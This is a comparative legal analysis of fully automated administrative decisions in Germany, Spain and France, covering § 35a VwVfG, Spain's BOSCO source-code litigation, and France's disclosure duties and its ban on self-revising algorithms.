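The sentence is important because German law is otherwise generous to authorities that use machines. Since 1976 the VwVfG has allowed authorities issuing decisions "with the help of automatic facilities" to skip the prior hearing, leave out the signature and, in some cases, omit the reasons. The main justification at the time was that computers had too little memory. Ludwigs and Velling no longer accept that argument, and they cite a leading commentator, Ulrich Stelkens, who calls the exception for reasons dead law. They do not conclude that authorities must stop using the exceptions.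 They think § 24(1) helps ensure a fair result in the individual case when there is no hearing.

This safeguard is limited, because an office that must consider what people tell it does not have to ask them anything. An applicant can add a remark if the form has room for one, but when the authority starts the procedure itself, as with a demand for an unpaid fee, the person may learn of it only when the decision arrives.

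### Vague terms, and discretion with one answer left

The two conditions of § 35a look clear, but three kinds of case fall near the line.

The most common difficulty is a vague legal term, as when a statute makes a permit depend on a "prevailing public interest". Because German courts fully review how such a term is applied, the decision is still bound, meaning it leaves no discretion, and the wording of § 35a allows a program to make it. Several scholars, including Stelkens, would forbid this. They argue that the legislature excluded margins of appreciation because such judgements are complex, and that their complexity does not depend on how closely a court reviews them. Ludwigs and Velling sympathise with the concern but reject the conclusion because neither the text nor the legislative history supports it. They expect § 24(1) to remove most complex cases from automated processing anyway.

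That expectation may be too optimistic. § 24(1) concerns facts, but a vague term can be hard to apply even when everyone agrees on the facts. In Berg's case, the office could know all about the €250 and still have to decide what "regular" means. Once a lawyer or a court has settled how to treat back pay, a programmer can write a rule for it, so a vague term becomes easier to automate as case law builds up.

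In the second kind of case, the law grants discretion but only one choice would be lawful. German lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero. For instance, a building authority that "may" intervene must do so if a wall is about to fall onto a playground. Because such a decision is in substance bound, Ludwigs and Velling would allow automation despite the wording of § 35a, but only where the reduction follows from general reasons that apply to a whole group of cases. The wall does not meet this test, because someone has to examine the particular situation to find out that no choice is left. A program that could establish this reliably would be doing the work that the second condition reserves for people.

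Discretion guided by internal guidelines is a harder case. A ministry may instruct its offices to waive repayment of any sum below €50, and the principle of equal treatment then obliges them to follow the guideline in normal cases. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case of permissible automation. Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, whose members stand to sell the software, goes further in its *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung* (2025), arguing that no "real" discretionary decision is left to protect where guidelines steer the discretion or the law itself indicates a normal outcome. It would keep people for decisions that need a complex assessment of the individual case, which it expects mainly in policing and in setting penalties.

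The weak point in Bitkom's argument is that somebody must check whether each case is unusual enough to deserve an exception. The law professors Mario Martini and David Nink raise this objection to automating decisions for which the law indicates a normal outcome. Bitkom's partial answer is to let the program grant claims that meet the programmed conditions and send all others to an official. That seems reasonable for applicants, but it gives less protection to competitors of a subsidised company or to a neighbour affected by a building permit.

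### What follows from a breach

If an authority automates a decision without permission, the result is still an administrative act, but an unlawful one. It is rarely void, meaning without any legal effect from the start. One reason is that partial and full automation are hard to tell apart, so the error is seldom obvious. Ludwigs and Velling cite the view that only gross breaches make a decision void, for instance when an authority automates a plainly unsuitable procedure and the program openly discriminates. In all other cases, the decision stands unless the person affected challenges it in time.

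Even a timely challenge may fail. § 35a governs how an authority decides, so a breach counts as a procedural error. Under § 46 VwVfG, a court does not annul a decision for such an error if the error obviously did not affect the outcome. The lack of effect is clearest for bound decisions, the only kind that § 35a allows to be fully automated. An authority that automates them without permission therefore risks little under the VwVfG, as long as its results are correct. It may still be breaching Article 22 of the GDPR, and § 46 does not change that.

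Scholars disagree about whether the authority can also repair the error afterwards. In December 2021 the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia considered a notice charging the fee that funds Germany's public broadcasters. The notice may have lacked the necessary permission, but the court saw no serious reason to doubt that the later ruling on the payer's objection had cured any breach. Ludwigs and Velling agree with the court. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer disagree, because § 35a is not on the statutory list of curable errors and because a decision by an official would be a new decision rather than a repaired one.

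The court's solution makes sense if an official reviews the objection. Martini and Nink argue that this stage must not be fully automated, because the authority has to review whether its decision was expedient as well as lawful. A payer who objects would then get a human decision, but the solution does not help the many people who pay without objecting.

When a program issues a decision that required discretion, nobody has exercised that discretion, so the decision is wrong in substance as well as in procedure. Ludwigs and Velling regard this defect as incurable, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think it may even make the decision void. Compensation is a separate question, because unlawful automation alone does not establish official liability.

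### Bavaria and Schleswig-Holstein

Bavaria's Digital Act (Bayerisches Digitalgesetz, BayDiG) of 2022 contains neither of the two conditions. Article 5(2) instead requires authorities to check fully automated procedures regularly for suitability, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to protect people through appropriate controls and legal remedies when they use AI. They must also offer advice and hearings by non-digital means, with easy-to-find contact details. Berg would benefit more from this last duty than from anything in § 35a, because it gives her a person to talk to.

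A challenge normally suspends a German administrative act, but an authority can order immediate enforcement anyway. In Bavaria, Article 12(3) allows such an order for a fully automated act only if a statute authorises it.

The Bavarian approach is more flexible, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer present it favourably. It also requires a lot of trust in the authorities, since Article 5(2) leaves the regular checks to the bodies that use the systems. One of the three things they check, cost-effectiveness, serves the budget rather than the citizen.

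Ludwigs and Velling noted in 2023 that neither the text of Article 5(2) nor its official explanation excluded discretionary decisions. According to the newspaper Bayerische Staatszeitung, Bavaria's parliament has since passed a Fifth Modernisation Act that expressly opens discretionary decisions to AI in all administrative procedures, with the votes of the two governing parties, the CSU and the Free Voters. Florian Herrmann, the minister heading the state chancellery, named grants, public procurement, the admission of traders to markets and simple building permits as sensible first uses.

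Herrmann argued that AI gives decisions a broader basis of knowledge, and that people also make decisions that fail in court. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the act a "blank cheque" with no restrictions and too little transparency, and said that people should decide cases that require experience and tact. Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only move the work from government offices to the courts.

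Herrmann's comparison with fallible officials is fair on accuracy, but it does not address the finance committee's argument that discretion requires a human will. The act's effect will depend largely on how offices apply it. Its supporters spoke both of letting AI make discretionary decisions and of AI "support" for them. If an official considers the system's proposal and can depart from it, the decision is only partly automated, which § 35a never prohibited. If no official does so, Bavaria has given up the second condition, though Article 22 of the GDPR still requires suitable safeguards.

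Schleswig-Holstein has kept both conditions. § 106a of its general administrative act copies § 35a, and in March 2022 the state passed a separate statute on data-driven technology in the administration, the IT-Einsatz-Gesetz. Ludwigs and Velling record that § 2 of that statute contains a limit corresponding to the second condition, so a learning system may not take over decisions that involve discretion or a margin of appreciation. Bavaria now permits, in principle, the automation of such decisions.

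### Little use, and a plan to reverse the rule

Authorities have hardly used § 35a. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find only a few practical examples, chiefly online vehicle registration and the broadcasting fee, for which the states' broadcasting treaty has permitted automated notices since June 2020. A few sector-specific statutes also permit full automation, including those on electronic waste, batteries and the travel expenses of federal staff. Full automation is more important than this short list suggests, because tax assessments fall under the Tax Code and need no separate permission.

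Bitkom blames the first condition, since provisions permitting full automation seldom exist in practice. The comparison with tax law lends this some support. But tax offices also handle millions of similar cases with data that arrive digitally, so they would probably have automated early under any rule. The legislature could also have enacted more permissions in nine years if ministries had pressed for them. Decision support faces few legal obstacles in Germany. An office can save time by having a program prepare the decision and an official sign it, which avoids § 35a but leaves open whether the official's involvement is meaningful.

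Germany's federal and state governments now intend to reverse the first condition. On 4 December 2025, the Chancellor and the state premiers agreed on the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, a programme of more than 200 measures. By the end of 2027, the governments want to revise their administrative procedure acts to make it easier to use AI. As part of this, the federation is to create a rule that allows automation unless a statute forbids it. The agenda names § 35a as a possible place for this rule.

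Such a rule would bring general administration close to tax and social law. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, so the new § 35a would itself have to provide the authorisation and safeguards for everything from parking permits to trading licences. Safeguards that are adequate for parking permits may be too weak for trading licences. For decisions that seriously affect fundamental rights, the constitution might still require a specific statute. The agreement does not settle what happens to the second condition. Bitkom wants to narrow it, and Bavaria's example will strengthen that demand.

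The federal government is already preparing a bill to revise the VwVfG. In its *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), it said in June that it aimed to bring the bill before the cabinet in the last quarter of the year. It wants deemed permits to become the rule rather than the exception. By November the interior ministry had a draft, which according to *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* (2026) would give companies a deemed permit after three months. The deadline for reforming § 35a is a year later, so that reform could come in this bill or a separate one.

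## Spain: naming the responsible body before the system runs

Spain puts fewer limits than Germany on what an authority may automate, but it has stricter rules on who is in charge. Article 41 of Law 40/2015, on the legal regime of the public sector, defines automated administrative action. It also requires an authority, before automating anything, to name the bodies that look after the system and the body against which people can bring a challenge. The rule applies to central government, the regions and the municipalities.

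### What counts as automated

Cerrillo-i-Martínez (2026), in *Spain*, breaks the definition in Article 41 into three elements: the authority acts entirely by electronic means, it does so within an administrative procedure, and no public employee intervenes directly. The article covers "any act or action", which includes both an automatic receipt for a form and a benefit refusal. This breadth may explain why it does not mention discretion. For years authorities mostly automated simple, routine tasks such as numbering the pages of a file.

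Some routine tasks have more serious effects. A state centre automatically processes speeding reports from cameras and has handled more than twenty million since its creation in 2007, according to a textbook chapter by Cerrillo Martínez (2026) in *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente*.

The definition in Article 41 helps judges but does not settle whether a decision is automated when an official approves four hundred refusals with a single click. On a literal reading, the click is a direct intervention by a public employee, so Article 41 would not apply. Article 22 of the GDPR still would, because the click is not meaningful human involvement. An authority could then escape the Spanish duty to name the bodies in charge but still be subject to the European prohibition. A court could avoid this odd result by reading "directly" to mean that the employee dealt with the individual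 case.

A Spanish office can more or less authorise itself to automate, unlike a German one. Under Article 13 of Royal Decree 203/2021, which implements Law 40/2015, the head of the competent central government body approves the automation in a resolution, which the body publishes on its official website. The resolution must list the available appeals and provide suitable measures to protect people's rights and interests.

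It is doubtful that the Spanish rules fully satisfy the GDPR. The SCHUFA judgment requires national law to provide three safeguards, but Article 41 secures only a way to contest the result, and Cerrillo-i-Martínez notes that Spanish data protection law adds no guarantees to those in Article 22 of the GDPR. The government could reply that the resolution fills the gap and that an ordinary appeal puts the case before an official anyway, but the safeguards would then depend largely on the body that wants to automate the decision.

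### Six tasks and one address for complaints

The authority must name the body or bodies responsible for specifying, programming, maintaining and supervising the system, controlling its quality and, where applicable, auditing it and its source code. It must also state which body counts as responsible if somebody challenges the result.

The first task on this list, defining the specifications, is legally the most important. In Spain, Anna Berg's office would have had to name a body in advance to define them, including what counts as "regular income". If the specifications do not mention back pay, that body is responsible for the omission, even if a contractor wrote the code.

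Spanish law reserves for civil servants tasks that involve exercising public power, even indirectly. Deciding what a statutory term means for every applicant seems to be such a task. If so, an authority may outsource a system's programming but not its specification.

Article 41 has weaknesses too. It requires the names of bodies, not of people, and one department may take on all six tasks and so supervise its own work. The audit is optional. The article also doesn't require the body handling challenges to understand the program. Berg would know where to send her complaint, but the official who opened it might have to ask another department what the software had done.

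Authorities can meet the duty with a general text instead of a separate decision for each system. The Autoridad Portuaria de Barcelona's *Instrucción reguladora del uso del sistema de actuación administrativa automatizada* (2023), published in the official gazette that September, regulates automated action in the port's ordinary management and procedures.

### How the seal ties an output to a body

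When an official signs a decision, the signature shows who made it. A program has no signature, so Article 42 offers two substitutes.

One substitute is the electronic seal. When the program finishes a refusal, it computes a short digital fingerprint of the document and signs it with the authority's secret key. A certificate from an approved provider links the key to the authority. Anyone who receives the refusal can then check that it came from the holder of that key and that nobody has changed it since. The other substitute is a secure verification code printed on the document. The recipient enters the code on the authority's official website and compares the copy stored there with their own.

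In the textbook, Cerrillo Martínez says such security measures are meant to guarantee three things: the identity of the body to which the law attributes the decision, that the decision reflects the administration's will, and that nobody has altered it. The seal guarantees the first and third well but does little for the second, because the program applies it to wrong refusals as well as right ones. The law provides the link between the output and the body's will. Some Spanish scholars once shared their German colleagues' doubts about this. In 2009 one of them, Martín, wrote that a decision without human involvement did not seem to fit the accepted concept of an administrative act. According to Cerrillo Martínez, most scholars since Law 40/2015 accept that such a decision can be an administrative act.

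Article 42 allows a seal for a whole administration as well as for a single body, so a refusal might carry only the seal of a region with tens of thousands of employees. Berg would then need the Article 41 designation to find out which body is responsible.

### Published lists, tax and the duty to give reasons

Naming the responsible body helps only if people can find the name, so Article 11 of Royal Decree 203/2021 requires every authority to keep an up-to-date list of its automated actions on its official website. Each entry must describe the system's design and operation, its mechanisms for accountability and transparency, and the data used to configure and train it.

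This duty is ambitious on paper, but practice seems to lag behind it. Cerrillo-i-Martínez, who finished the chapter in October 2024, found no registers or inventories of automated administrative actions in Spain. The general transparency law of 2013 does not mention such actions. Some regions and cities have gone further. A Valencian law of 2022 requires authorities to publish a list of their algorithmic systems, with a risk level and contact point for each, and Barcelona's city council decided in 2023 to set up a municipal register.

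Tax law has had a similar rule since 2003. Article 96 of the General Tax Law requires a tax administration that acts automatically to identify the bodies responsible for programming and supervising the system, and those that decide appeals. Under Article 100, an automated reply counts as a formal decision where the procedure provides for such a reply. Article 41 later extended the same approach to the whole administration and added specifications, maintenance, quality control and audits. Article 96 lets taxpayers know whom to turn to after a decision but, unlike the German Tax Code, doesn't give them a field in which to ask for an official.

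Article 35 of Law 39/2015, the general code of administrative procedure, sets out the duty to give reasons. (Cerrillo-i-Martínez places the duty in Law 40/2015, a separate statute of the same date.) An authority must briefly state the facts and legal grounds when it restricts someone's rights or legitimate interests, and when it exercises discretion. Article 35 makes no exception for automated decisions. Notin's *Necesidad de motivación e invalidez de los actos administrativos* (2021), a legal article on decisions that rely on algorithms, makes the general point that administrative law still applies to such decisions even when there are few special rules for them.

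Berg's one-line refusal arguably satisfies Article 35, but such a brief statement may not help much. Cerrillo Martínez argues that authorities must go beyond the ordinary duty to give reasons and also explain why the system reached its result, for example by indicating which data it used. Spanish legislation contains no separate right to such an explanation, so Berg would have to rely on the GDPR.

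### Should people keep the discretionary decisions?

Because Article 41 does not mention discretion, scholars disagree about whether an authority may automate discretionary decisions. In 2019, Juli Ponce Solé proposed reserving certain decisions for people, which he called a *reserva de humanidad*, and recommended banning AI from the exercise of discretionary powers. Alejandro Huergo Lora argued a year later that an authority may use algorithmic predictions when exercising such powers, "among other factors".

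If a prediction is one factor among several, somebody still has to weigh it against the others, so the decision is only partly automated. Huergo Lora therefore does not defend a program that exercises discretion alone, at least in the passage that Cerrillo-i-Martínez quotes. His disagreement with Ponce Solé is narrower and concerns whether an official may consult a prediction at all. On that point Huergo Lora seems right, because it is hard to justify letting an official read an expert's forecast but not a statistical one. The stronger concern behind Ponce Solé's ban is that officials may simply follow the prediction.

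Andrés Boix is bolder and thinks that AI could contribute most where authorities have discretion. Cerrillo Martínez advises caution and thinks its use there should depend on the task and on how the technology develops. In his view, AI does better than officials where the problem is simple or the data are plentiful, but makes far more errors than they do where the data are poor and the situation uncertain. This is a sensible guide to accuracy, but it doesn't address the objection that a choice between lawful outcomes has no correct answer against which to measure errors.

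The government's July 2021 Charter of Digital Rights supports reserving discretionary decisions for people unless legislation allows automation with suitable guarantees. The Charter is not binding, but several regions have adopted binding rules.

| Region | Rule |
|---|---|
| Catalonia (2010) | Authorities may use automation to check whether a case meets the legal conditions and to declare the consequences |
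| Aragon (2021) | No automated action where the decision requires subjective criteria |
| Extremadura (2023) | The regional government may act through AI systems, with duties to publish and keep records |
| Balearic Islands (2024) | No automated action that involves value judgements |
| Galicia (2025) | In principle, AI may issue formal decisions only if they need no subjective assessment or legal interpretation |
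| Castilla-La Mancha (2025) | A person must validate AI decisions, with an exception for the same simple cases |

Aragon and the Balearic Islands are closest to Ponce Solé's position, and their rules cover every kind of program. Extremadura is closer to the opposing view, since its decree-law relies on safeguards instead of excluding a class of decisions. The region must publish how the system decides, and the responsible body must record its checks of the system's logic and risks.

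A 2019 law in Galicia required the regional administration to promote automated action, but a 2025 law restricted what AI may decide. The new limit is stricter than Germany's § 35a in one respect, because it excludes decisions that require legal interpretation even when they involve no discretion. A decision on whether back pay is "regular income" would be one example. But the limit applies only to AI systems, so a program as simple as Berg's may fall outside it, even though it has an answer to that question built in.

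### BOSCO: a discount that a program grants or refuses

The most important Spanish case on automation concerns BOSCO, a program that decides who gets the *bono social*, an electricity bill discount for "vulnerable consumers". The discount was 35 per cent for most of them and 50 per cent for those in severe need, according to *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo (Supreme Court) judgment that ended the case. The income limit depends on the size of the household and on circumstances such as disability or being a victim of gender violence. Large families, people on the minimum pension and some others qualify whatever their income.

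The Ministry for the Ecological Transition is responsible for BOSCO, and the Ministry of Industry's IT department runs it. A consumer applies to an electricity company, which has five working days to enter the data. BOSCO checks the application against official databases, including those of the tax agency and social security. Within another five working days, the company learns whether the applicant meets the requirements, but it does not see the personal data behind the answer. The company follows the result and informs the applicant, and no official takes part in the process.

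Sometimes BOSCO can't complete the check. The first judge in the case did not consider this a refusal, since the applicant could then submit documents. But under the ministerial order that the Tribunal Supremo quotes, the company has to reject the application and pass on the reason BOSCO returns. If the applicant does not pursue the matter, the result is the same as a refusal.

The arrangement also makes it harder to see who answers for the result. The first judge treated the result as an administrative act of the ministry, open to an ordinary appeal, but the decree on the discount sends consumers who disagree to the consumer protection services. An applicant therefore deals with a company that only passes on the result and a complaints office that does not run the program.

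Civio, a non-profit organisation that monitors public authorities, noticed errors in BOSCO's results and argued in court that the program refused the discount to widows who qualified and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount, while the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the complicated procedure and the lack of information about refusals as well as the software, so the gap does not measure BOSCO's error rate. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, half a million people who might have been eligible were refused.

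### Seven years to get the source code

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply in time, which counts as a refusal. Civio then complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which reviews such refusals.

In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code. It rejected the ministry's national and public security objections because the ministry had hardly argued them, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code. Civio then received a functional analysis and a set of test cases, and went to court for the rest.

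A central administrative court in Madrid dismissed the claim on 30 December 2021. The judge reasoned that an administrative body, not a computer program, issues the decision, and that the decision's legality depends on the legislation, not on the software. The judge added that anyone who disagreed could appeal, and that the two documents showed how the system worked. Disclosing the code, in the judge's view, could help attackers find unknown weaknesses and reach data on disability or gender violence. Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) criticised the ruling for treating the code as a danger to public security and national defence.

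The Audiencia Nacional, the national court that heard the appeal, agreed on 30 April 2024. It regarded intellectual property as enough reason to refuse, and found that Civio had not disproved the security risks.

The lower courts' argument about legality is partly persuasive, because the discount is a bound decision and a judge can check it without reading the code. The state's lawyers also relied on this, arguing that a consumer has to show that she meets the requirements, not that BOSCO malfunctioned. But judicial review helps only people who appeal. A widow who receives an unexplained refusal may assume that she does not qualify, and if the program refuses widows in general, most of them may never reach a court. The functional analysis doesn't solve the problem either, because it describes what the program is meant to do, and errors can arise when somebody turns that description into code.

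On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned the earlier rulings and ordered access to the source code. It based its decision on the constitutional right of access to public records. This right lacks the strongest constitutional protection, but it is closely linked to several fundamental rights that have it, including effective access to a court. Authorities must therefore interpret its limits narrowly and weigh the interests in each case.

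The court derived from this right a principle of "algorithmic transparency", under which authorities that automate decisions must give the public access, "to a greater or lesser extent", to the basic features of the algorithm or to its source code. The wording allows for cases where a good description is enough. BOSCO was a strong case for disclosure because it determines people's rights, those rights are social ones for people in need, and it returns a positive or negative result without reasons. The court also cited a November 2024 decision in which the Spanish data protection agency classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. As with SCHUFA's scores, the decision has already been made elsewhere when a company acts on the result.

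Civio lost on copyright. It had argued that BOSCO translates the rules into code, so it works as the real regulation for each applicant and falls outside copyright, because Spanish law does not protect legislation or official decisions. Boix has likewise argued that authorities should adopt and publish some algorithms as they do regulations, while Huergo Lora insists that algorithms are not regulations. The Tribunal Supremo sided with the state, holding that BOSCO is a computer program that applies the rules and that copyright protects its code. Civio had accepted this by the hearing in July 2025.

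However, the court held that the state could not rely on copyright to refuse access merely because somebody might use the program without permission. The state had to show that refusal was justified and proportionate to the interest it wanted to protect, which is difficult for an authority that has no plans to sell its software.

The court acknowledged that disclosing code can expose security weaknesses, but observed that authorities can usually foresee such risks and design their systems to reduce them. This argument is more convincing for new software than for BOSCO, which began operating in 2017 and whose developers may have expected its code to remain secret. The ministry might have to fix weaknesses in the program before releasing the code.

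The judgment supports requests for the source code of other programs, but each request will have to be weighed separately. An authority could argue that disclosing a fraud filter would help people evade it, and the code of a machine-learning system would reveal much less about how it reaches decisions than BOSCO's code does. Unlike France, which regulates access to public source code by statute, Spain still leaves much of this to the courts. Anyone whom BOSCO wrongly refused would have to seek compensation through state liability, which in Spain does not depend on fault.

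It is unclear whether the ministry has complied with the ruling. Civio's page of case documents, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, describes the ruling as granting access to the complete code. The judgment is the latest document there, and the page has no record of Civio receiving the code. This is only weak evidence of non-compliance, because Civio may not have updated the page. Civio asked in 2018 for the code then in use, and if the ministry has since corrected the program, the current code may no longer show why people were refused at the time.

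## France: disclosure duties and the ban on self-revising algorithms

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 made the source code of public software an official document that anyone can request, and required authorities to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. The Act settled much of what Civio later spent seven years arguing about in Spain. In 2018 Parliament permitted fully automated decisions, on conditions that consist largely of these disclosure duties. French law is therefore less restrictive than German law about which decisions can be automated, and depends more on whether the authority can explain the result.

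No French statute defines an automated decision. According to *France* (Lanna, 2026), the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, and an advisory council on digital policy both describe one as a series of computer operations on several items of data to obtain a result. This describes a calculation but doesn't specify who decides, so it would not help determine whether refusals are automated decisions when an official approves four hundred of them with a single click.

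### Four duties of disclosure

The 2016 act placed its duties in the code on relations between the public and the administration (code des relations entre le public et l'administration, CRPA). Lanna counts four duties: a notice on the decision, an explanation on request, the publication of general rules and access to source code. An authority must give the notice and, on request, the explanation whenever it bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing, even if an official took part. Anna Berg would therefore have these rights in France whether a program alone refused her claim or an official signed the refusal after reading a score. Under the GDPR, her right to an explanation would depend on which of these happened.

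Under Article L. 311-3-1 of the CRPA, the decision itself must state that the authority used an algorithm. This notice also gives the purpose of the processing and tells the person how to ask for an explanation. Berg's refusal, "Your income exceeds the limit", contains none of this.

If she asks, the office has to give her four pieces of information in an intelligible form:

- how far, and in what way, the processing contributed to the decision
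- which data it used and where they came from
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to her situation
- the operations that the processing carried out

The third item is the most useful to Berg because it would show that the program compared a single month's pay with the limit. The list dates from a decree of March 2017, eight years before *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*. The decree requires disclosure of the weights, which the CJEU did not require. For a model with eighty inputs, a table of eighty weights might satisfy the third item, but most claimants would hardly understand it.

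Article L. 312-1-3 requires public bodies with at least fifty staff to publish online the rules behind the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions. People can therefore read these rules before they receive a decision. Because the duty covers only the "main" algorithms, an authority has some room to choose what it publishes.

The right to source code is the broadest, because a person can use it without being affected by any decision. In March 2016 a Paris court ordered the tax administration to release the code of its income tax simulator, and the Digital Republic Act later confirmed that source code is an administrative document. An authority can refuse if disclosure would endanger certain interests, including public security, the security of its computer systems and the detection of offences. The detection of offences is an obvious ground for an office that runs a fraud filter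 to cite. Anyone who is refused must first go to the commission on access to administrative documents, whose opinions do not bind the authority, and can then go to court.

Lanna finds that French authorities design most of their algorithms themselves, including those for income tax, family benefits and unemployment benefits. That makes it easier for them to meet these duties, because they can seldom cite a supplier's trade secrets as a reason not to disclose. Policing and security are the exception. For example, four companies designed the video surveillance software for the 2024 Olympic Games in Paris.

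### Article 47: a general permission with conditions

Article 47 of the French data protection act repeats the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR but exempts individual administrative decisions that meet certain conditions. Lanna writes that France has no general legal basis for algorithmic automation, only several texts that together outline a legal regime. For decisions about individuals, however, Article 47 comes close to a general legal basis, because it covers every field of administration, requires no further statute and does not exclude discretionary decisions. The rule that Germany's governments plan to adopt by the end of 2027 would be rather similar.

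One condition is that the authority complies with the duty to give notice and explain. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been null. This is a tougher sanction than in Germany, where a court may leave an unlawfully automated decision in place because the outcome was correct. But the sanction has two weaknesses. First, the CRPA also requires the notice for partly automated decisions, but Article 47 makes only fully automated ones null, so an authority that forgot the notice has a reason to claim that an official took part. Second, the omission is hard to notice. If the refusal does not mention a program, Berg will probably assume that an official read her file, and has no reason to look for a missing notice.

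Even if she finds out, the office can issue the same refusal again with the notice added. The sanction gives authorities a reason to fix their letters, which is useful when a program sends thousands of them, but it does not help Berg with her back pay.

The appeal is more likely to do that. An administrative appeal is a complaint to the authority itself or to its superior, and Article 47 bars an authority from deciding one solely by automated processing. French law does not normally require a hearing before an office rules on an application, so the appeal may be Berg's first chance to tell anyone about the €250. The rule also provides the human intervention that the CJEU demanded in SCHUFA, five years after Parliament adopted it. The official may still consult the program, and if the official only ran it again, Berg would struggle to prove that the decision rested on nothing else.

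Article 47 also excludes sensitive data, including data on health, religion and ethnic origin, from full automation, and it does not use the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. An official must therefore take part in deciding a disability benefit claim that rests on medical data. The exclusion protects people whose circumstances are often hard to describe on a form, but it also denies them the faster decision other claimants get.

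Finally, the controller must understand and control the processing and how it changes, so that it can explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how the processing was applied to them. This condition led to the ban on self-revising algorithms.

### What the Constitutional Council decided in 2018

A group of senators challenged the provision before it came into force. The French Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) can review a statute at that stage. Its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) deals with the rule under its earlier number, Article 10.

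The senators argued that an authority that decides by algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations. They were especially worried about self-learning algorithms, because an administration whose software revises its own rules no longer knows which rules it applied. In their view, it would also have handed the software the rule-making power that the constitution gives to the prime minister, and nobody could publish the rules in advance because nobody could predict them.

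The Council upheld the provision. It rejected the objection about rule-making by reading the permission narrowly. An authority may use an algorithm to assess a person's situation, but only under rules and criteria that the controller has defined in advance, and the algorithm may apply only the law in force. On this view, the algorithm makes no rules, so the administration has not given up any power.

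That answer works well for bound decisions but is less convincing for discretionary ones. French authorities may adopt guidelines on using their discretion, but they must depart from them when a case calls for it. A program that applies only predefined criteria will miss circumstances nobody foresaw. The Council did not address this difficulty. If the person appeals, an official can correct the result.

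The Council then inferred from the duty to explain a rule that Article 47 does not state. Under the CRPA, secrecy can excuse an authority from disclosing how an algorithm works. The Council held that an authority may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose the algorithm's principles without harming a protected secret. An office that has to keep its fraud model secret must therefore involve an official in the decision. The German tax filter would pass this test, because it only selects returns for an official to review. BOSCO might have failed it if Spain had applied the same rule, because the ministry kept its code secret on security grounds.

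The ban on self-revising algorithms follows from the controller's duty to explain in detail how the algorithm treated a particular person. To do so, the controller must know which rule the algorithm applied on the day of the decision, and it cannot know this if the software has changed the rule since anyone last checked it. The Council therefore ruled out using an algorithm as the sole basis of an individual decision if the algorithm can revise the rules it applies "without the control and validation" of the controller.

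This limit appears only in the reasons for the ruling, not in the operative part, which declares the provision constitutional. The limit probably binds authorities and courts anyway, because reasons necessary to a ruling of the Council are also binding, and the Council relied on the limit when it found that the statute contained adequate safeguards.

### Which learning systems the ban reaches

The ban applies to machine learning only when a model can change its own rules without the controller's approval. Suppose the housing office uses a model that adjusts its weights every night based on the previous day's cases. Two tenants with identical incomes could get different answers on Monday and Tuesday, and no one at the office could say which rule had changed. Under the ban, that model cannot decide alone. If the office instead retrains the model once a year, tests the new version and then freezes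 it, the ban does not apply, because the rules change only when the controller approves the change.

A model that never revises itself can still be unlawful, because keeping a rule fixed does not make it understandable. An office could keep perfect records of every version of a large neural network and still not know why the latest one refused Berg. The duty to explain in detail is therefore probably a stricter limit in practice than the ban on self-revision.

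The Council did not say what validation involves. An official might approve an update because the new version made fewer errors in testing, without looking at what had changed for people with fluctuating pay. The controller has then validated the model's average performance but not the rule that applies to Berg. If that is enough, validation could become an empty formality. A stricter reading would require the controller to be able to say, before release, which groups of applicants the new version treats differently and why. The duty to explain supports that reading, since a controller who cannot say this about a group will struggle to explain an individual case. (The question becomes harder still with AI agents, which can change how they work without any retraining.)

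The ban also applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis of the decision. A self-revising model may advise an official.

### Parcoursup and the universities' own rankings

University admissions tested how far Parliament can relax these duties. Since 2018, school leavers have applied to higher education through Parcoursup, a national platform. It replaced a system that relied partly on drawing lots for oversubscribed courses.

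Each institution first ranks its applicants, and many use software for this, for example to weight marks in mathematics more heavily than marks in history. A national algorithm then uses these rankings to send out offers. The ministry has published the national algorithm's code, but the institutions' own algorithms do more to determine whether a particular applicant gets in.

The 2018 statute on admissions shielded the local algorithms from disclosure to protect the secrecy of the admissions committees' deliberations. It treated the CRPA duties as fulfilled once institutions had told applicants that they could ask for the criteria and the academic reasons behind the decision on their own application. When the student union UNEF requested the local algorithms, the Conseil d'État held in June 2019 that only applicants could obtain such information, and only about their own case.

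UNEF then challenged the statute itself. In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the Constitutional Council recognised for the first time that the right of access to administrative documents has constitutional rank. It derived this right from Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, under which society may call every public official to account. Parliament can limit the right in the general interest, provided the limits are proportionate to their aim.

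The Council accepted most of the limit on disclosure because secrecy protected the committees' independence and applicants could find out why they had been rejected. It also noted that an institution may not base its decision on an algorithm alone, because a committee has to assess the merits of the applications. But the Council found it disproportionate that the statute gave other people no access to the criteria even after the admissions round had ended. It upheld the statute on condition that every institution publishes, after the round, the criteria it used and how far it used an algorithm.

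UNEF thus won recognition of the constitutional principle but obtained little information. An institution can probably comply by reporting briefly that it ranked applicants by their marks with the help of a spreadsheet, without giving the weights. The report also appears too late to help that year's applicants, so it is more useful to the next year's applicants and to researchers comparing institutions.

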